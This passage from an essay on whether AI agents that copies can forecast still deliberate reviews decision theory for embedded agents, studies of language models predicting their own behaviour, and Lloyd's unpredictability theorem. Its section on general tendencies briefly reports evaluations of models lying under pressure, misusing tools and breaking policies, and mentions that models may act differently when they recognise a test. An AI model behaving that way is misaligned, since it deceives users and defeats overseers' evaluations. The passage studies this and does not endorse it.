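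If the agent's mixture contains a grain of truth, its predictions become more accurate over time, including its predictions about itself. It may eventually be 99.9% sure, before comparing the routes, that it will take the tunnel. It will still compare them, and it will take the tunnel because the tunnel has the higher expected reward, not because it was 99.9% sure. The agent is like the woman in Hieronymi's example in this respect, who is certain that she will marry her partner.

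### Keeping every action possible

The rule for updating on an action divides by ρ(a | h), so it fails if the agent is certain that it won't take the action. To prevent this, Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's beliefs to contain a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives positive probability to every possible history and to every action that might follow it. This is a formal counterpart of epistemic openness, because the agent's beliefs then don't rule out any of its options. It is slightly stricter than Levi's serious possibility, which can have probability zero.

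Meulemans and colleagues also define a stronger condition for single universes. A universe is *fully supported* if it gives a positive probability to every history and to every action that might follow. A deterministic universe can't meet this condition, because it allows only one action at each point. But an agent that is uncertain which deterministic universe it is in can still give every action a positive probability. Full support is therefore more like metaphysical openness. The agent needs only a grain of uncertainty to compare its options, and this is more like epistemic openness.

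An easy way to provide one is to give a little weight to a universe in which everything happens at random. Suppose the routing agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a universe where it takes the bridge, and gives the other 0.1% to the random universe. Its credence that it will take the tunnel is then 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which is enough for the formula to work. But the agent takes the tunnel only in the random universe, so it will judge the tunnel by what happens there, where the traffic counts carry no information about the journey. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example had a similar problem.

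It would help to include universes that are normal except that the agent takes the tunnel. But a positive probability only guarantees that the agent has some opinion of an option, not that the opinion is sensible.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The standard conclusion is that both should defect, even if they are copies of each other.

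An embedded agent may reach a different conclusion, because its own choice is evidence about what a copy will do. Let c be its credence that the other player is a copy that will act as it does. If the other player isn't a copy, let q be the probability that it cooperates, whatever the agent does. The expected rewards are

cooperate: 2c + (1 − c) × 2q
defect: c + (1 − c) × (1 + 2q).

The value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is 2c − 1, so the agent should cooperate if c is more than 0.5, and q makes no difference. For example, if c is 0.8 and q is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. If c is 0.4, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting is worth 1.6.

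The agents needn't be so confident at first. Meulemans and colleagues imagine two copies that play repeatedly, care only about the current round and don't know that they are copies. Since they run the same policy, they do the same thing in every round, and each round gives them more evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the agent's prior would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that also defected. If the players are copies, only one policy had to behave like this, but if they are independent, two did. The odds that they are copies are therefore 1/m times what they were at the start. If c starts at 0.2, and m falls as shown, the agents switch to cooperating in the fourth round:

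| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Credence that the other player is a copy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

If m never fell below 0.25, the agents would defect forever, so the result depends on the initial credence as well as on the evidence. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this credence should be high because they favour simple hypotheses, and a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

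This is unlikely to persuade a causal decision theorist, who evaluates an act only by what it causes. They could accept that the other player is probably a copy and still defect, because defecting doesn't *make* the copy defect. Meulemans and colleagues reply that their approach makes cooperation possible and that it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason won't convince anyone who thinks cooperation is irrational here, and the second is mostly about convenience. But there is something odd about a theory on which an agent should consider getting 3 while its exact copy gets 0, because that outcome can't happen if both are deterministic and have the same input.

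When the agents are certain that they will both cooperate, defecting has a probability of zero, so their expectation of what would happen if they defected is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by treating certainty as the limit of a series of less certain beliefs. If an agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε, then the probability that the other player defects, given that the agent does, is ε/ε = 1. This remains true as ε shrinks to zero, so the agent expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

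But the agent could reach the same certainty from different beliefs. If it gives probability ε to the outcome where it defects and the other player *cooperates*, defecting is worth 3, however small ε becomes. Both series of beliefs end with the agent certain that both players will cooperate, but only the first makes cooperating the best choice. As long as the agent cooperates, it won't find out which series is right.

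### One oracle for everyone

Two embedded agents that play this game are each predicting an agent that is predicting them. A reflective oracle prevents an endless regress by giving everyone the same consistent set of predictions. Assuming that everyone shares one set is a large assumption, because there may be several consistent sets. For example, a program could ask whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle would be right about this program if it always answered yes, always answered no, or tossed a fair coin. Two agents with different oracles could therefore each have consistent beliefs about the program and still disagree about what it would do. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. Real agents would need some other way to agree on one, such as a convention.

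Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the predictions of the mixture itself. Programs that run forever without producing an output can distort predictions made with a reflective oracle, but not these. However, all agents that use the inductor must start with the same credences, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can start with different ones. Agents that use the inductor also can't plan over an unlimited future.

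No real computer could be either kind of oracle. Wyeth and colleagues emphasise that their results are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that get arbitrarily close to the right answer. But the program can't determine how close each approximation is, which is a problem for an agent that must choose a route in 60 seconds. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on agents that predict each other, because it always gives a prediction without simulating the whole regress. Its predictions may be wrong, however, unlike the oracle's answers.

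### Beliefs that confirm themselves

An embedded agent can keep making bad choices forever, even with a perfect oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, each agent can have beliefs that make its own policy seem best and that its experience will never contradict.

For example, suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes and the tunnel takes 10, but the routing agent believes that the tunnel would flood if it went in, so it always takes the bridge. All its predictions about its own actions and about what it will see are correct, and it never discovers that it is wrong about the tunnel. A grain of truth doesn't help, because it guarantees accurate predictions only about what actually happens. The agent in the five-and-ten problem was stuck in much the same way, except that it had a valid proof.

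The theorem shows only that such beliefs exist, and a reasonable choice of initial beliefs might exclude them. These theories usually start with a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can express. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a prior can give weight to every hypothesis and still make "do nothing" count as almost the most intelligent policy. Meulemans and colleagues use a specially chosen language to show that Self-AIXI may never learn to choose as well as its own beliefs would allow, even if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that this could happen only in exotic cases. A sensible designer would presumably avoid such languages, but the theory has no criterion for which languages are sensible.

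Curiosity doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because an agent that expects a catastrophe in the tunnel won't think it is worth going in to check. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI should occasionally take a random action, and argues that this would bring its performance close to the best possible without the assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed. Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true.

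If an exploring agent's random numbers come from a seed, a copy with the same seed will explore at the same moments, so the dispatcher can still forecast the agent's route. But when the agent acts purely at random, its judgement makes no difference to what it does, so it lacks the efficacy that deliberation requires. It has to give up that efficacy occasionally to find out whether its deliberation is any good.

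## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Self-AIXI has a separate set of hypotheses about itself, and its designers can prove theorems about how accurate those hypotheses become. A language model has no such set, so someone has to prompt it for a forecast of its behaviour, which it generates with the same network that it would use to act. Only experiments can show how accurate these forecasts are.

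### Predicting oneself and predicting another

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave language models short prompts, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt to the same model and asked what the second character of its response would be. A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the model's next number would be even, or whether it would pick the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

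Before extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This doesn't yet show that the model has special access to itself, since it could have learned its habits from the examples, as another model could. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of information, an equally capable second model should predict the first model as well as the first predicts itself.

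| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B on short tasks | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o on short tasks | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives in to hints or doubts about its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On the short tasks, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. On one task, Llama also forecast how often it would give each response more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though its examples recorded only its most likely response. Llama's forecasts were off by 8.7 points on average, and GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama were off by 21.3.

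Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to respond more like a different model, without asking it anything about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that only repeated memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a hint or an "Are you sure?". For longer responses, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response. Binder and colleagues suggest *self-simulation* as an explanation. In a single pass through its network, a model may work out the word it would write and then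 pick out the second letter, but it can't write a whole film review in one pass.

### Self-knowledge or family resemblance

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that similarity could explain Binder's result. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better just because it predicts similar models better. In the same way, a woman's twin might predict her better than a stranger would, without being able to read her mind.

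Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. They measured the probabilities each model gave to two possible next words, then asked it which word was the better continuation. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. After allowing for how similar the models were, the researchers found no such advantage, even with nonsense sentences that had no right answer. The result was the same for questions about grammar, where the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

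This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training. But it shows that GPT-4o is a poor control for Llama, because the two differ in so many ways. A more convincing test would be to train a near-twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour and see whether Llama still predicts that behaviour better.

Researchers also disagree about what it would mean if models predicted themselves better than they predict others. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic accepts that they do. He attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned, and doesn't think it shows awareness of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly argue that a model which simulates itself has privileged access to information but need not represent its own states *as* its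 own states. This matters more for whether a model can introspect than for whether it can predict its own behaviour, since a model that makes its prediction by doing the task internally may still be right.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence on whether models have this advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal workings did better than other models trained to explain those same workings, even more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. Some of that advantage may come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, although one family of models without such reasoning had the advantage too. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned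 to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each was as accurate about the other as about itself.

A model may have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour when it can compute the answer in a single pass, but lose it when the question involves comparing two runs. For example, to predict whether "Are you sure?" would change its answer, a model has to work out its answer both before and after that question. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because at least one study with hints, which also involves comparing two runs, did find an advantage.

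### Reporting how much each reason counts

A person who knows how much she cares about light, space and quiet can often predict which flat she will choose. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models also know how much weight they give to different features when they choose. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. For instance, "Macbeth" was buying a flat and might have a weight of 70 for natural light and −30 for high ceilings. Each decision-maker always took the option with the higher weighted total.

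They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights behind those choices. They used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in fresh conversations how heavily they weighed each feature. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports tracked the learned weights perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

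| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and they had no recent choices of their own to infer them from. Training the models to report accurately also improved their reports on decisions for new characters, where they used weights they hadn't been trained to use. For these decisions, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

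Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes. The models were choosing on behalf of characters, so it isn't obvious that the weights they reported were their own. Still, their reports were about what influenced their choices, so the models could in principle have used them to predict those choices.

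### Forecasts of general tendencies

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way, instead of predicting single responses. For example, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects. Nine evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and breaking a company's policies. The main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

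| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

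The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a general theory of how AI systems behave. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than that of the others (0.27 against 0.25). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every subject.

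The newest models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than the small ones, although the margin of error is wide enough that they could still be modestly better. In the evaluations that used tools, some of the newest models behaved so uniformly that there was no variation to predict. The experiments also couldn't rule out that models behaved differently because they recognised they were being tested.

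Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible reason why their results are worse than Binder's. When someone asks a network what its next word would be, it may compute that word in the same pass, but no single pass computes how often it gives in to objections across hundreds of conversations. Predicting that rate would require a record of its behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models such records, a separate model given the same records made better forecasts than the models themselves.

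They also fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the models as they used to be. A forecast disclosed in a message can defeat itself in much the same way. (Binder and colleagues had noticed a small shift of this kind, and trained the second model on the first model's behaviour *after* its fine-tuning.)

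### Predicting success before a task

An agent deciding whether to take on a job needs to predict whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

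In a second experiment, models decided whether to accept each of nine contracts in turn, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that a model would succeed at half of them. Some models, notably Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures to turn down more contracts, while others kept accepting. The decisions were roughly rational given the models' own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. A model can use such an estimate when deliberating about whether to attempt a task.

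Models' forecasts don't reliably improve as the work goes on. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer programming tasks with up to 70 tool uses, and asked for a new estimate after each use. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident along the way. Similarly, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that had seen a proposed solution judged their chances less accurately than agents that hadn't started.

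Agents can't foresee some failures from the task alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested agents that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and gave their confidence at each step. It measured the chance that a successful run had received higher confidence than a failed one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the runs came from different tasks, confidence in the first few steps scored about 0.83. When they were attempts at the *same* task, confidence at the start scored only 0.53 in one set of results and 0.40 in another. This is what one would expect if the attempts started from the same text and diverged because of later random draws that the agent couldn't foresee.

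### Asking a model and running a copy

Binder and colleagues admit that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model will do in a situation can run it there. The dispatcher does this by running a copy of the routing agent. The copy needs no self-knowledge, because it makes the choice instead of predicting it. If the run is repeatable and the copy has the same file and seed, it will make the same choice as the agent.

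Suppose the dispatcher instead asked the agent, before it started, which route it would choose. A quick answer might take one pass through the network, while choosing a route takes thousands. A short computation can sometimes give the result of a long one. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so someone can find it without doing the whole multiplication. But there may be no such shortcut for predicting the agent's route. The question also adds text that isn't in the copy's file, and this may lead the network to name a different route from the one it would choose.

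An agent can predict its behaviour more accurately if it may reason before it answers, but then it is hardly predicting. Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning in their single-step tasks because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then "predict" that it would succeed. Likewise, an agent that spends 60 seconds reasoning about which route it *would* choose may simply be choosing one. Its answer would still be less reliable than the copy's, because it would be reasoning from a different text.

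### Predicting the next token and predicting a chain of reasoning

A language model may seem to have no gap between predicting and acting. In the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token of text that people have written. When it acts, the decoder picks each token using the same kind of probabilities. If the customer-service agent gives looking up the order a probability of 0.637, that number can seem to be both its prediction of what comes next and the chance that it will look up the order. Each token would then be rather like a decision in Velleman's sense, a belief that makes itself true.

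If the decoder samples from a language model's next-token probabilities without altering them, the model's choice of token can't depart from them, because they are its tendencies to behave. This makes it partly right to call them predictions of its behaviour, but it is also a reason not to, if a prediction is a belief based on evidence. Later training adjusts the probabilities to favour responses that people want, and they then needn't be estimates of anything. Song and colleagues also found that a model can't necessarily report these probabilities when asked. Its report is another piece of behaviour, with its own input and probabilities.

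The gap certainly returns when an agent reasons before it chooses. Let S be the agent's state at the start and c a chain of reasoning it might write. The probability that it will end up choosing the tunnel is

P(tunnel | S) = Σ P(c | S) × P(tunnel | S, c),

where the sum covers every possible chain. Suppose that the agent, if it had to answer immediately, would say "tunnel" with a probability of 0.4. But 90% of its chains of reasoning notice a discount on the toll, and after noticing it the agent chooses the tunnel with a probability of 0.95. The other chains leave the probability at 0.4. The chance that it will choose the tunnel is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895. The agent's token probabilities are the same throughout, yet its immediate answer is a poor guide to its eventual choice.

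The model never computes this sum over possible chains of tokens. With only two plausible tokens at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ chains, or about 10³⁰. A fixed seed leaves only one chain, but finding its hundredth token ordinarily means generating the 99 before it. At each step the agent has probabilities for its next token, but it may have no accurate forecast of the rest of the chain.

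The size of the gap depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model on forecasting questions without letting it reason. On 67% of questions, the model gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, so if it had used its immediate answer to predict its answer after reasoning, it would have been wrong about a third of the time.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models about their later output without fine-tuning them first. When the models had to name a particular word among the first ten they would write, the best, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 60.4% of the time. Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview was right only 42.6% of the time. Across all tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, but this study, unlike Song and colleagues', didn't control for similarity.

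Naphade and colleagues also compared three sets of answers to ethical dilemmas: a model's choices after reasoning, its immediate choices, and its immediate forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning. GPT 5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The researchers conclude that the model has hidden access to the results of reasoning it hasn't done.

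That may be too strong, because their measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses action A in 80% of its reasoned runs. An immediate answer that gives A a probability of 0.99 favours the right action but has a divergence of about 0.43, while a 50–50 forecast has a divergence of only 0.19. A model could therefore improve its score by hedging, even if it has no idea which action it will choose. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, is consistent with this, since asking for a forecast spread the network's attention more widely over the text. A better test would count how often the forecast favours the action the model later chooses.

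Other researchers have predicted a model's choice by reading its internal activity. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to tell whether a model would call a tool, and in some cases it could tell before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activity the classifier read, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, similarly predicted, after the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its answer would be correct. Despite its title, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) also relies on outside classifiers.

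These results suggest that some choices are largely settled earlier than the written reasoning implies, so there may be a shortcut to predicting them. But researchers, not the models themselves, made these forecasts. A network can contain information about its choice that it can't use when asked about that choice, just as a doctor may learn something from a patient's pulse that the patient hasn't noticed.

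### Showing a model a forecast of its choice

No published experiment seems to have shown a language model a forecast of its own choice and then let it choose. The closest precedent is a study of people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), in which 201 participants made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI never updated its method, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants' choices moved towards its predictions. Participants saw each prediction only after choosing, so the study didn't test the effect of seeing a forecast before making a choice.

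Researchers could easily run such a test on a language model. They could take a set of choices like the routing agent's, with good reasons on both sides, and first run the model on each without any forecast. Then, like the dispatcher, they would run it twice more from the same seed, telling it once that a copy had chosen the bridge and once that a copy had chosen the tunnel. This would show whether the model picks the option it is told the copy chose, picks the other one, or makes the same choice regardless.

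A model might conform only because it treats the message as advice, or because the word "tunnel" makes it more likely to write "tunnel". To separate these explanations, the researchers should attribute the choice to an unrelated model in some runs, and in others mention the tunnel without saying that anyone chose it. They could also vary how reliable the model believes the forecasts to be, and whether the message arrives before the model starts reasoning or halfway through.

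The researchers would also need to know whether the model believes the forecast. Asking it would add text that might change what it does next. Because the model is a program, they can instead save its state just after it reads the message and run two copies from that point. They ask one copy how likely it is to take the tunnel and leave the other to choose. Suppose the first copy answered "99%" while the second went on comparing tolls and traffic, and chose differently when the tolls changed. The model would then be behaving much like Hieronymi's woman, who trusts her friend's prediction and still has to decide whether to adopt.

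## Whether an agent that its copy can forecast still deliberates

The dispatcher learns which route the agent will take by running a copy of it. The agent has the same program, but simple arithmetic shows that it cannot first run itself on the morning's file, see which route it chooses, and only then start to deliberate.

### Why a program cannot run itself first

Suppose a program's run takes T steps in total and includes a complete, step-by-step run of the same program on the same input. The inner run must also take at least T steps. The program has some work of its own to do as well, such as starting the inner run and reading the result. If this takes c steps, then

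T ≥ T + c,

which is impossible if T is finite and c is more than zero. A program with these instructions never finishes, because the inner run starts an inner run of its own, and so on without end.

The limit applies to a program's run and not to its code, since a program can store all of its own code. A program can also run itself on a different input. For example, a common sorting program splits a list in half and runs itself on each half, which works because the lists keep getting shorter. The limit also allows shortcuts. If the route depended only on the toll, an agent that knew this could look up the toll and predict its route in the first second. But when no shortcut exists, as may often be true of a model that reasons at length, the agent can find out what it will choose only by doing the reasoning.

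Running the copy on a faster machine does not solve the problem. In the third set-up, the agent starts a copy on a machine ten times faster, waits for its answer, and then reasons for 60 seconds. If the agent takes T seconds altogether, the copy takes T/10, so T = 60 + T/10, which gives T = 66⅔. No real set of machines could achieve this, because each copy has the same instruction and must start another copy on a machine ten times faster than its own, without end. The tenth copy alone would need a machine 10 billion times as fast as the agent's.

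If an agent does whatever its copy did, its route would be undetermined even with infinitely many machines to run the copies. The runs could all choose the bridge or all choose the tunnel, since none of them would choose first.

### Lloyd's theorem

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) asks whether anyone could have a general method for predicting decisions. He assumes that the laws of physics govern how people and machines decide, and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. A *decider* takes a question and answers yes or no, or never answers. A general method would return any decider's answer to any question, given the question and a description of the decider.

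Lloyd first uses Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A method that could forecast every decider would also determine which of them ever reach a decision, which Turing proved impossible.

This doesn't apply to the routing agent, which always chooses within 60 seconds. Lloyd therefore gives a second argument, about deciders with a time limit, whose silence at the end counts as a no. It is always possible to predict such a decider by running it until its time is up. But Lloyd argues that no general method can always be as fast as the deciders themselves:

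1. Suppose a method can forecast any decider's answer to any question within the time limit.
2. Give each decider a number, and let these numbers also serve as questions.
3. Build a contrary decider. When someone asks it a number, it uses the method to forecast how the decider with that number would answer its own number, and then gives the opposite answer.
4. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider also meets the time limit. It is therefore one of the deciders and has a number.
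5. When someone asks it its own number, it has to give the opposite of the answer it gives. This is impossible, so the method can't exist.

The theorem shows that any general method of predicting decisions must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. It doesn't show that any particular decision is hard to predict, and Lloyd accepts that some deciders are always predictable. But he also says that anyone who wants to know a decision beforehand must put in at least as much effort as the decider. That is true of a forecaster who simulates the whole decision, but simulating all of it may not be necessary.

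Lloyd himself provides a good counterexample. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

The theorem is also about the number of computational steps, not the time they take. The dispatcher's copy takes as many steps as the agent but performs them sooner, so it can finish first without violating the theorem. Lloyd accepts this too. He imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain and tells her what she will decide before she has decided, which he thinks she would find "demoralizing".

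Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a decider asks itself: whether it is a decider, whether a computer could simulate its reasoning, whether it can model its own and others' behaviour, and whether it can predict its own decisions. He thinks a decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will, but the test doesn't determine whether that belief is true. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, but a phone's operating system might pass, and so might the routing agent. Lloyd regards his argument as a precise version of MacKay's logical indeterminacy.

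Ismael finds Lloyd's argument peculiar. Even if an agent could easily simulate its own decision, she says, it could use the result to do something else. She thinks this ability to defy any revealed prediction better explains why people think they are free. But the two seem to be explaining different things. Lloyd's argument helps explain why an agent usually doesn't know its choice in advance, while Ismael's explains why telling the agent the prediction may not settle what it will choose.

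### Chaos and incompleteness

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict accurately. The argument combines Gödel's work on the limits of proof with the theory of chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error ε grows at a rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable error, δ, after a time of about

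t = (1/λ) log(δ/ε).

For example, suppose errors double every second and the largest tolerable error is 1. Predictions stay useful for about 20 seconds if the initial error is a millionth, and for only about 30 seconds if it is a billionth.

Ganguly claims that no agent can compute this horizon for every chaotic environment. That may be true, but the paper only sketches a proof, and the sketch has gaps. To show that computing horizons is as hard as the halting problem, Ganguly would have to explain how someone could use a program that computes horizons to find out which programs halt. Ganguly says only that the two problems are related. Similarly, Gödel showed that a consistent system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, but it doesn't follow that the system can't prove a particular claim about how quickly its errors grow. An agent that knows λ, δ and ε can estimate its horizon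 with a one-line calculation.

Even a complete proof wouldn't affect the dispatcher's forecast, because chaos magnifies an initial error and an exact copy has none. Chaos would matter if the two machines rounded numbers differently, but the routing example rules this out.

### What the agent knows in each set-up

When the dispatcher keeps the forecast sealed, the agent knows what is in its file and may know that a forecast exists, but it doesn't know which route it predicts. The agent and the copy have the same input, so the copy's run exactly predicts the agent's choice.

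If the file describes the arrangement, the agent can't tell whether it is the slow run that controls the van or the fast run that sends its answer to the dispatcher's screen. Adding "You are the original" to the file wouldn't help, because the copy would read this too. But the uncertainty gives the agent no reason to prefer either route, since both runs will choose the same one.

When the dispatcher discloses the forecast, the agent learns which route its copy chose when given only the file. The message changes the agent's input, so the copy's run shows only what the agent would have done without the message. The forecast still matches the agent's actual choice if "tunnel" is a fixed point, meaning that the agent chooses the tunnel even after being told that its copy did.

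The agent can learn from the message both a prediction of its choice and the result of comparing the tolls and the traffic, since the copy compared them as the agent would have. An engineer may use a colleague's figure instead of repeating the calculation, and the agent could similarly stop early and choose the tunnel because the comparison favoured it. It would then be relying on the copy's reasoning about which route is better. It would not be relying on that reasoning if it chose the tunnel just because someone predicted that it would.

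In the third set-up, where the agent runs its own copy, it never learns anything or chooses a route, because each copy starts another without end. The designers could solve this by telling the copy not to start another. The agent would then read the copy's answer at 8:00:06 and reason until 8:01:06. But the two runs would no longer have the same instructions, and only the agent would have an answer to read. The agent would in effect disclose a forecast to itself, and that forecast would again show only what it would choose without one.

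The dispatcher could still predict the agent's choice by running the whole arrangement on two fast machines. The inner copy would take 6 seconds and the outer one another 6, so he would have the answer at 8:00:12, 54 seconds before the agent finishes. The limits on what an agent can compute about itself don't prevent this.

### Whether the agent's reasoning is idle

Even when the forecast is sealed, one might still doubt that the agent deliberates. By 8:00:30, the agent's answer has existed on the other machine for 24 seconds, so it may seem that its reasoning can no longer make a difference.

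Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, discuss a similar worry about John, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One morning he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his apartment, including his brain, and locked the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will do. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can tell John that they knew about the omelette before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes later, they can open the safe and show him that it reached the same result without any input from his thoughts that morning.

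Krumm and Müller argue that whether John has free will can't depend on how fast the simulation runs. It depends instead on whether the simulation also had to "think about" John's wife in some sense. If it did, they suggest, John can still be the source of his decision, because the computer contained another representation of him.

This seems to be the right reply to the objection that the agent's reasoning makes no difference. The copy got its answer by comparing the tolls and the traffic. If the file had listed the tunnel as closed, the copy would have chosen the bridge, and so would the agent. The answer is available in advance because the copy has already done the reasoning, so its availability doesn't show that one could reach it without reasoning.

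Some reasoning is idle. Krumm and Müller describe a program that calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without giving any output. Another program could recognise this one and immediately predict that it will output nothing, because the calculation doesn't affect the output. A routing agent could be similar if it always took the tunnel before 9 o'clock and spent its 60 seconds writing a comparison of the routes that didn't influence its choice. The dispatcher could then forecast its route before 9 from the time alone.

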